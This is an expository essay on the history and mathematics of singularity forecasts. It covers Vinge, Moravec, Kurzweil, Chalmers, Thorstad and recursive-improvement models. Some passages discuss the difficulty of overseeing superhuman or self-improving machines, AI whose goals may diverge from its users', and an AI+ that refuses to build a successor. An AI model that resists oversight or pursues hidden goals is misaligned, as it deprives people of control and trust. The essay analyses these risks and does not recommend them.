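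Vinge based the dates mainly on the steady improvement of hardware, although nobody knew how much hardware a human mind needs. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought that the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute much more than people generally believed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If power doubles every two years, closing these gaps would take about 20 or 66 years from 1992, putting hardware parity in 2012 or 2058.

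Moravec's range, counted from 1992, runs from 2002 to 2032. Vinge's own range of 2005 to 2030 falls just inside it. Yet he expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and thought that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If so, he should have allowed for dates well after 2032. He allowed more time in a magazine interview two years later. In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly (1995) asked Vinge how far into the future or past he would travel. Vinge chose fifty years ahead, or 2045, because if he was right the singularity would have happened by then. By 2003 he had returned to his original range, which he still considered reasonable.

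All these dates assume that the singularity will happen, but Vinge took seriously the possibility that it would not. In September 1998 he ranked four possible outcomes. The first was a very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems (large numbers of small networked computers), and the second was no singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software. None of the four was a conventional AI project.

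Vinge also described what people would see if the singularity were not coming. In the 1993 version, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". It would seem like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

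Ten years later he thought he had missed the strongest objection, which was about software. Even with enough raw power, people might be unable to organise the parts into a superhuman mind. He expressed this as a half-joking law, that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware:

S = k log H

Here S is the effectiveness of the software, H is the effectiveness of the hardware, and k is a constant. If hardware doubles every two years, log H rises by the same amount every two years, so software improves at a steady pace, with no runaway growth. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would bring the same gain in software. In 2005 he listed the symptoms as large software projects that fail, demand for hardware that falls behind supply, and software too poor to support radical new hardware.

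Some of these signs are difficult to interpret. The clock speeds of ordinary processors leveled off in the mid-2000s, much as he had said, but mainly because of heat rather than the difficulty of design. Engineers kept increasing total performance by running many processors in parallel. Large software projects have failed in every decade since the 1960s, including decades when software improved greatly. The signs he gave that the singularity was approaching are no clearer. One was that new ideas were spreading in eighteen months instead of decades, but he conceded that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.

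### How much can anyone foresee?

Vinge had told Kelly, without qualification, that things beyond the singularity would be "completely unknowable". Hanson wanted someone to examine such claims closely. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

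Hanson had already made a basic objection in July, in the post *Re: The Singularity* (Hanson, 1998). Forecasting always gets harder the further ahead one looks, whatever the starting date. A person in 1893 couldn't have imagined 1950, so a person in 1993 who can't imagine 2050 hasn't discovered anything special about the years in between. Vinge needed to show that prediction would suddenly get harder at some point, and his evidence was the analogy with the rise of humans among the animals.

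The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody could have a reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't tell which actions would help. Vinge's advice to set the initial conditions carefully assumes that people can foresee at least some of the consequences.

Vinge weakened his claim, and Hanson, in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998), accepted that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. Vinge now claimed that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson complained that this seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", with no defence of how soon or how fast. Hanson was right that Vinge had not defended the timing, but the weaker claim about understanding could still be false, for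 instance if superhuman minds turned out to be good at explaining themselves.

Finney questioned another analogy, that people would understand superhuman minds no better than insects understand people. He wrote that insects may understand nothing, but they behave as if they had a simple model of the world, and the model works on humans. A butterfly that avoids large animals will often escape a child with a net, and cockroaches have long lived successfully in human houses. People might similarly predict a few simple facts about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. The insect examples are less comforting than Finney suggests, because the butterfly's model helps it escape nets but not insecticide or a new car park, which kill far more butterflies.

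Yudkowsky, who took part in the 1998 debate, later made a better argument with his chess example, in which a spectator can foresee the winner but not the moves. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points, and one rated 800 points above should score about 99 percent. The result therefore becomes easier to foresee as the gap in ability grows, even though the moves become harder to foresee.

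This works because everyone knows what a chess player is trying to do. With a superhuman machine, people could predict the outcome from its abilities only if they also knew its goals. Bostrom thought they often would, since people would choose those goals unless someone made a serious mistake.

Vinge can therefore claim that people would find the particular inventions of greater minds harder to foresee than those of other people, but not that they would foresee nothing. He also never showed that the difficulty begins at a definite point. Losing this foresight is more serious when the greater minds' goals are in doubt. A client who can't follow her brilliant lawyer's tactics can still expect to win the case, as long as he is on her side. If the other side has bribed him, she may not be able to tell from his tactics.

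## 1999 to 2024: Kurzweil's singularity of 2045

The experts whom Vinge cited disagreed by a factor of ten million about how far computers were from matching the brain's raw power. Ray Kurzweil thought he could estimate the gap closely enough to name a year. He used the same method as Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose forecast Vinge had reported. Both estimated how many calculations the brain performs per second, then projected the falling price of computing to find when an affordable machine could perform as many.

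### Moravec's estimate, from the retina to the brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements about a million times in each image, and handles about ten images a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion (10⁹) instructions a second. Moravec multiplied this by 100,000 because he estimated that the brain is about that many times as large as the retina.

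He put the retina's area at less than a square centimetre, but it lines most of the inside of the eyeball and covers about eleven. That mistake alone makes his estimate more than ten times too high. He also assumed that tissue involved in planning does as much computing, for its size, as tissue that detects edges, and nobody knows whether that is true.

Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue played about as well as Garry Kasparov, and its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and one thirtieth is the value needed to make the two figures agree.

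Moravec's dates had already moved several times. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, written in the 1970s, he thought engineers could close a millionfold gap between computers and the brain in ten years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains that this would have taken an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never came. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach 10¹³ operations a second, his estimate for the brain at the time, by 2020 or 2030. Ten years later he had raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ and lowered the price to $1,000, so the target required a hundred times as much computing per dollar. He still expected computers to reach it in the 2020s or around 2030, because he had found that computing was getting cheaper faster than he had thought.

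This hardware forecast has been fairly accurate. A graphics card that cost about $1,200 in 2023 could perform about 50 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or several hundred trillion of the less precise calculations that neural networks use. Moravec's figure of 100 trillion is between the two.

Moravec also claimed that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster computers. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Robin Hanson asked whether it would then make sense to give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest. AI companies have since given fairly small teams enormous amounts of computing power, and progress sped up.

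### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil also needed a reason for the price curve to continue. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. He added that success attracts money, which speeds up progress further. He thought the same law governed biological evolution, from the first cells to human beings.

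Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. Because the doubling time was shrinking, he called this double exponential growth.

The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), derives this from a simple model. Let V be the computing power a dollar buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ constants:

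V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

In the first equation, computing power is proportional to knowledge (W), and in the second, knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the second equation gains another growing factor and the growth becomes double exponential.

Kurzweil calls the first equation conservative because innovations tend to multiply each other's effects rather than add to them. But his model leaves out the possibility that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. If the difficulty of the next discovery rises in proportion to existing knowledge, the second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂V/W = c₁c₂, a constant, and knowledge grows linearly. Any exponential growth would then have to come from spending. Accelerating returns therefore follow from the model's assumptions,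 and the evidence for them has to come from the chart.

Kurzweil's singularity is a time when growth would look vertical to someone living through it. His curve, unlike von Foerster's population formula, never reaches infinity. He considered equations that do, but rejected them because infinite knowledge seemed impossible with finite matter and energy.

### How he got 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's power by counting connections. About 10¹¹ neurons, with 1,000 connections each and 100 to 200 calculations a second per connection, come to roughly 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. He fitted this formula to the twentieth-century machines:

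S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

S is the number of calculations a second that $1,000 buys in year Y. For 2023, the exponent is 1.23, and 3.4 to that power is about 4.5. Six times that is 27, and subtracting 11 leaves 16, so $1,000 should have bought 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2023, as many as one human brain performs. Kurzweil rounded the human race up to ten billion people, whose brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations a second. According to the formula, $1,000 will buy that many in about 2049.

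Neither of Kurzweil's two famous dates comes straight from the formula. He gave the first, 2029, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), as the date for a machine that can pass a Turing test by conversing in text so well that judges can't tell it from a person. He accepted that, besides the hardware, someone would have to find the software. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) expected scientists to find it by working out how the brain works. They would have good models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, and human-level AI would follow by the end of the decade.

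AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs how he reached the second date:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. The world will by then be spending at least $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000.
3. So each year's new machines will perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second, as many as all living human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so a year's new machines will perform 10³⁵, a billion times as many as all living human brains.

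Kurzweil set the singularity at the fourth step because he thought the change in the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason for this judgment. If machines as powerful as the whole human race arrive every year from the early 2030s, that could easily be disruptive enough. The factor of a billion makes more sense as an upper limit, by which something drastic should already have happened.

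The year 2045 is also less exact than it looks. Under the formula in Kurzweil's appendix, $1,000 would buy about 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations a second in 2045, which would make that year's machines about 24 million times as powerful as all human brains, not a billion times.

### If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand

Kurzweil also estimated that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection in the brain would take 10¹⁹ calculations a second. He used the lower figure because he thought a machine needed only to do the same job as each region of the brain. The table applies his formula to his main estimate and to estimates a thousand times lower and higher.

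| Calculations a second in one brain | Year $1,000 buys one brain | Year $1,000 buys all human brains |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2013 | 2042 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2049 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2032 | 2055 |

If the brain needs a thousand times more computing than Kurzweil thought, the first date comes about nine years later and the second about six. The second moves less because the formula's doubling times keep shrinking. By the same reasoning, the singularity would slip from 2045 to the early 2050s. Kurzweil was therefore right that such errors make little difference, as long as computing follows the curve.

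### A singularity with people inside it

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as the culmination of a merger between people and their technology, after which there will be no distinction between human and machine. Vinge's superhuman intelligence, by contrast, might have nothing to do with people. Kurzweil expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to computers. Human intelligence would then expand along with machine intelligence, because the two would be the same thing.

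In Vinge's prisoner analogy, the human overseers are separate from the machine they confine. If people merge with the machines, that separation ends. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil says that the singularity comes when progress is too fast for "unenhanced" human intelligence to follow. His date for the singularity is therefore close to a date for the end of human monitoring, but only for people who refuse the enhancement.

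Enhanced people would have a different problem. Suppose Mira has an implant that does 99.9 percent of her thinking, and it recommends that she sign a contract. Her biological brain can't check the reasoning, so she has to trust it, much as people now trust hunches without being able to inspect the brain processes behind them. But unlike her brain, which has served her all her life, the implant is a product that a company sold her. She would need some way to tell whether it was serving her or the company, which would be harder because the implant is part of her.

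The merger would also come too late to help people oversee the first human-level machines. Kurzweil expects those machines by 2029, and connections between the brain and computers in the cloud during the 2030s. On this schedule, people with ordinary brains would have to spend at least a few years overseeing machines that outperform them in most fields and could already be improving their own designs.

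### S-curves, knees and a chart that ends today

The physicist Theodore Modis, in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), objected that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. Real growth tends to follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. For example, rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run short of food.

An exponential and an S-curve are very hard to tell apart early on. The logistic, the standard S-curve, falls below the matching exponential by exactly the share of its ceiling it has reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling it is 1 percent lower, a gap too small to see on a chart like Kurzweil's, where each step up the axis is a multiple of the one before. The quantity could still grow by up to a hundredfold from there before reaching the ceiling.

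Kurzweil had already accepted that each technology follows an S-curve. He replied that when one flattens out, another takes over, as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. This fits the past well, but four transitions don't guarantee a fifth. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips. The industry still relies on silicon rather than nanotubes.

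Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected to the "knee of the curve", the point where Kurzweil says that exponential growth turns explosive. An exponential has no such point, because where the curve seems to shoot up depends on where the chart stops. If a quantity doubles every year, a ten-year chart seems to shoot up in about the eighth year. On a twenty-year chart, the eighth year looks flat, and the curve seems to shoot up in about the eighteenth.

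Kurzweil's definition partly answers this. He calls the knee the stage at which a trend becomes noticeable, and gives the example of lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than 1 percent of a lake when the owner goes on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later. The lake has a fixed size, so there is a time when the owner should start to worry. But for computing, someone has to choose the limit, and the date depends on that choice. The formula reaches the capacity of one human brain in 2023 and that of all human brains in 2049. Kurzweil has also changed his date for the knee. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach it, and in 2024 he wrote that the sharply steepening part of the curve had begun in the early 2020s.

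Kevin Kelly criticised another of Kurzweil's charts, "Countdown to Singularity", in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). The chart plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the other shows how long it was until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking towards the present.

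Kelly objected that such a chart would have pointed to the present whenever someone drew it. People remember more events from recent times and divide them more finely. Suppose a monk in the year 1000 lists great events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years before his time. The gaps between them are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, so he gets a straight line and concludes that history is about to reach its climax.

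Kurzweil had tried to rule out personal bias by combining fifteen lists of events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. But the people who made those lists all lived at about the same time, so they could all have the bias that Kelly described. Modis, who supplied two of the lists, drew the opposite conclusion about where the trend was going. The chart also doesn't support 2045, because its line runs towards the date it counts back from. The computing chart is much better evidence, since anyone can check the price and speed of an old machine.

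### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded a large brain-research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged the software side of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that human-level software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the mind, and that such understanding gets harder to extend as it deepens, because each discovery reveals more complications and requires more specialised knowledge. They called this the complexity brake. They thought that evolution had refined each structure in the brain separately, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of copies of the same part. They expected people still to be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

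Kurzweil replied within weeks, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011), that the brain can't be that complicated. The human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concerns the brain. That is far too little to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. He also denied that software was standing still. On one standard planning problem, he noted, programs had become 43 million times faster in fifteen years, and better hardware accounted for a factor of only about a thousand.

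The genome argument shows that the brain's initial design is compact, but not that the brain is easy to understand. The genome may resemble the programs Max Newman described in 1951, whose behavior even their authors can't predict. An adult brain also contains a lifetime of learning that isn't in the genome.

AI Impacts concludes that the disagreement depends largely on how fast useful understanding of the brain is growing, and that settling it would take better measures of progress in neuroscience. Engineers built the language models of the 2020s by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without first learning how the brain handles language. Although Allen was right that understanding is slow, he was wrong that people had to understand intelligence before they could build much of it. As a result, engineers now have very capable systems that they can't fully explain.

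### What the 2024 book kept and changed

Kurzweil has consistently repeated his dates. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him giving both 2029 and 2045. He keeps both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), and PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he stood by them in an interview about the book.

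Kurzweil's own figures suggest that computing has fallen behind the schedule he set in 2005, although he writes in the new book that the world has "kept on schedule for the Singularity". He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, but his 2005 formula implied a rise of about 220,000 times by 2023. Improvement also slowed instead of continuing to accelerate. The doubling time was about a year in 2005, and the formula required it to fall to eleven months by 2023, but he now gives it as about sixteen months.

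This affects the dates far more than an error about the brain. If computing power per dollar starts at the formula's value for 2005 and doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain in about 2028 and of all human brains in about 2073, instead of 2049. The four extra months per doubling, with no further acceleration, thus move the last date by twenty-four years, compared with six for a thousandfold error about the brain. Higher spending could offset some of the delay, since Kurzweil's argument for 2045 concerns all the machines built in a year. But at that pace, the world would have to spend more than a million times his assumed trillion dollars to meet the 2045 date.

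Kurzweil may also have scaled down the event he predicts. In 2005 he predicted that the machines built in 2045 would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence, and in 2017 that people would multiply their own intelligence a billionfold by 2045. In 2024 he predicted that they would extend their minds "many millions-fold". These figures may be loose, but a million is ten doublings short of a billion, or about thirteen years of progress at the new pace.

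The NZ Herald quotes Kurzweil as saying that we can't anticipate the behaviour of something thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain. In the book, he accepts that the change is beyond people's present intelligence, but expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 has held up better than the hardware forecast behind it. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil considers much harder than the usual ones. If a machine passes by then, he will have been right about the date, although computing improved more slowly than he expected and the software didn't come from the detailed brain models he thought it would need.

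## From 2007: rival definitions and the mathematics of runaway growth

By 2007, writers were using "singularity" for Good's, Vinge's and Kurzweil's ideas, often in the same article. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about this "Singularity paste" in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and separated the ideas into three schools. Each school has a fairly modest "core" claim and a much bolder "strong" claim.

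| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make minds smarter still | The process runs away and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits |

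The three core claims support each other, but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecast for 2099 might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That would contradict the event horizon, which holds that nobody can predict what happens after that point. It would also contradict the intelligence explosion, because chips should improve much faster once their designers think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

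Kurzweil's own forecast has this problem. He expects machines to match people by 2029, but he fitted his computing curve to machines that people designed and extends it unchanged past that date. The other two schools also conflict, because to say that an intelligence explosion will end in superintelligence is to predict something beyond the horizon.

Yudkowsky also rejected definitions from which nothing follows. The Extropians' list of frequently asked questions had once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down, and he asked why that moment should matter. Anders Sandberg, however, included this meaning among the nine in his survey of the subject. He then compared the mathematical models behind the meanings, from rough sketches to economists' models of growth, and found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical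 growth. If people could copy minds as they copy software, growth would probably be extremely fast. The argument then depends on whether returns to intelligence increase.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wanted to state Good's argument so carefully that an opponent would have to say which step fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument goes:

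1. Unless a "defeater" intervenes, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++ soon after, with the same exception.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will eventually exist.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument is much less ambitious than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

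A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that prevents a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion true by definition.

Chalmers gives two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Neither argument depends on a particular method, which has helped the premise stay credible. He lists machine learning among the possible routes and doubts that anyone will succeed by writing the program directly.

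The second premise depends on whether the method that produces AI is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the process to produce geniuses. Simulating a brain has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. But a learning algorithm is extendible, since engineers can improve it or train it for longer.

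The third premise contains Good's explosion. Chalmers supports it with a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can then make a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. The thesis only has to hold long enough to reach that level. But if the gain halved with each generation, intelligence would level off, as in Good's argument, in this case at about 21 percent above the starting point. Chalmers considers such diminishing returns the most serious obstacle within the argument itself. He replies that even small differences in design ability seem to matter enormously, and compares Turing, who designed a computer, with the average person, who designed nothing of importance.

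He also shows that the argument doesn't depend on general intelligence, which many people doubt is a single thing. It needs only some ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about. Programming ability might grow explosively and improve scientific ability too, while the ability to make peace hardly improved.

Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely thing to stop an explosion. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI+, because a foreign power might then build it first. Vinge had made the same argument about bans. Chalmers added a possibility that Vinge's argument does not cover. An AI+ might itself refuse to create a more intelligent successor because it had worked out that doing so was not in its interest, for much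 the same reasons that worry people.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Chalmers's premises don't say how quickly the gains arrive. A simple equation does:

dI/dt = c·I^k

I is intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, and c is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent k measures how strongly the current level of intelligence affects further progress. The table shows how many years it takes to reach each level, starting from I = 1 with c = 0.1 a year, so that growth begins at 10 percent a year in every row.

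| k | I = 2 | I = 4 | I = 8 | I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 20 | 36.6 | 612 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 | 69 |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.99 |

When k is 1, growth is exponential, and intelligence doubles every 6.9 years. When k is 0.5, intelligence rises by more each year, but its growth rate falls from 10 percent at the start to 5 percent by year 20. When k is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula, I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), reaches infinity in ten years.

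Any k above 1 gives infinity at a finite date, but that date may be distant. With these starting values, it comes after 1/(0.1 × (k − 1)) years, which is 20 years if k is 1.5 and 100 years if k is 1.1. So even if intelligence feeds on itself strongly enough to explode, the explosion may not come this century.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described the case of k = 2 in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985) and called the final date the "infinity point". Suppose that a community of human-level machines takes four years to double its own speed. Working twice as fast, it needs two years for the next doubling, then one year, then six months. The sum of 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on is 8, so the machines become infinitely fast after eight years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically separate from an intelligence explosion, since a faster machine is not necessarily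 more intelligent. If each new machine were both twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would become infinite at the same time.

Nothing physical can do this, because every calculation takes some energy and time, and a finite machine has limited amounts of both. Von Foerster's population curve had the same defect. However, the infinity point can still be informative if the feedback continues until the machines reach a physical ceiling. With k = 2 and c = 0.1, intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level less than four days before the ten years are up, and a million times about five minutes before. The date would therefore be about right whether the ceiling is a thousand or a million times the starting level.

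The date means less if some step in the loop takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month, because building and testing a new system takes that long. In the same example, the doubling time shrinks to about a month after almost ten years, when intelligence has risen 64-fold. Growth is then exponential, at one doubling a month, and never becomes infinite. Intelligence would still increase 4,096-fold each year, and most people who fear an explosion would count that as one.

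Another difficulty is that intelligence has no natural unit. Chalmers concedes that changing the measure, for instance by taking its logarithm, could make his argument fail. If intelligence doubles every year on one scale, it rises by a fixed amount every year on the logarithmic scale, so two people could watch the same machines and report k = 1 and k = 0 respectively. An infinity point is more robust, because if a quantity goes to infinity in year ten, so does its logarithm.

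### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, and attacks the growth that is supposed to follow. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five reasons for doubt:

- Sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
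- One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit and can't speed up the rest, it runs only ten times faster.
- Physical limits get in the way, as when transistors approach the size of atoms.
- Intelligence seems to rise much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has brought only steady, linear gains.

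Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that remain are the ones that are hardest to catch. He argues that machines can't escape this problem by being better researchers, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

He also thinks Chalmers's example of Turing proves very little, because it concerns a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example doesn't show that design ability rises with intelligence. Chalmers could reply that his argument works for design ability alone, but then Turing's computer would have needed some design ability, and it had none.

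Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) is more mathematical. He divides the effort that goes into improving a system by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Suppose that people working at a constant rate double a machine's capacity every 18 months. Each doubling adds more capacity than the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling as capacity rises. Now let the machine add its own effort, equal to the people's at first and growing with its capacity. The equation becomes:

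dI/dt = c·I·(1 + I)

Here c is 0.693/18 per month, so capacity doubles every 18 months when people work alone. With the machine helping, capacity doubles after 7.5 months and reaches infinity after 18. For large I, the equation behaves like the k = 2 case.

Thorstad replies that Bostrom has misread the history. The steady doubling came from Moore's law, and the research effort behind it was not constant. The industry needed eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep chips improving at the same pace. The number of transistors on the best chips also rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. This is a good objection to Bostrom's choice of k, but it doesn't show that k is below 1.

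The objection about linear gains is weaker than it looks, because whether gains are linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so 400 extra points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly while its odds grow exponentially. Thorstad could fairly answer that neither number measures how good a program is at designing its successor, and that people who predict an explosion should provide a measure of that ability.

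The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have a more basic reply to the claim that ideas get harder to find. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, they argue that growth can still reinforce itself if the returns to new ideas diminish slowly enough. In Thorstad's pond, the fish become harder to catch, but each catch pays for more boats. Whether the total catch grows faster and faster depends on which effect is larger, and both can be measured.

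### From k to the returns on research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) try to compare the two effects. They imagine that AI systems have taken over all AI research while the stock of computer chips stays fixed, so any further progress must come from better software. They say software has doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful cognitive work. They measure the returns to research with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research work done on it.

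They illustrate this with a single machine researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows, even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half. If the work needed then rises by half with each doubling, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months.

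Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The cases differ in whether each doubling needs more than twice as much work as the last, that is, whether r is below 1.

This connects r directly to k. If W is the total research work so far, software S grows as W^r. Automated researchers do work in proportion to S, so dW/dt is proportional to S. Together these make dS/dt proportional to S^(2 − 1/r), so:

k = 2 − 1/r

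| r | k | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 times |
| 1 | 1 | the same |
| 1.4 | 1.29 | 0.82 times |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.63 times |
| no diminishing returns | 2 | 0.5 times |

The last row shows that Solomonoff's infinity point depends on a strong assumption. For k to equal 2, each doubling must take no more work than the one before, however many have already happened. But an explosion needs only r above 1, which allows for quite severe diminishing returns.

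Moore's law, Thorstad's own example, shows how large the difference is. Over 43 years, research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so r is about 5. Chip research did get much harder, but it would still have accelerated if the chips had been doing the research and nothing else had slowed it down. In practice, people did the research, and chip factories take years to build.

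For AI software, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software, the central estimates are:

- computer chess, 0.8
- linear programming, a method for finding the best way to use limited resources, 1.1
- the amount of data that game-playing systems need to learn, 1.6
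- programs that solve logic puzzles, 3.5

A preliminary analysis gave language models a value at least as high as the one for computer vision. Most of these values are above 1, and Eth and Davidson conclude that a software explosion is plausible.

Progress might be dramatic even if it eventually fizzles out. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before it slows down. If r is 1.4 and the first doubling again takes a month, the formula reaches infinity in five and a half months.

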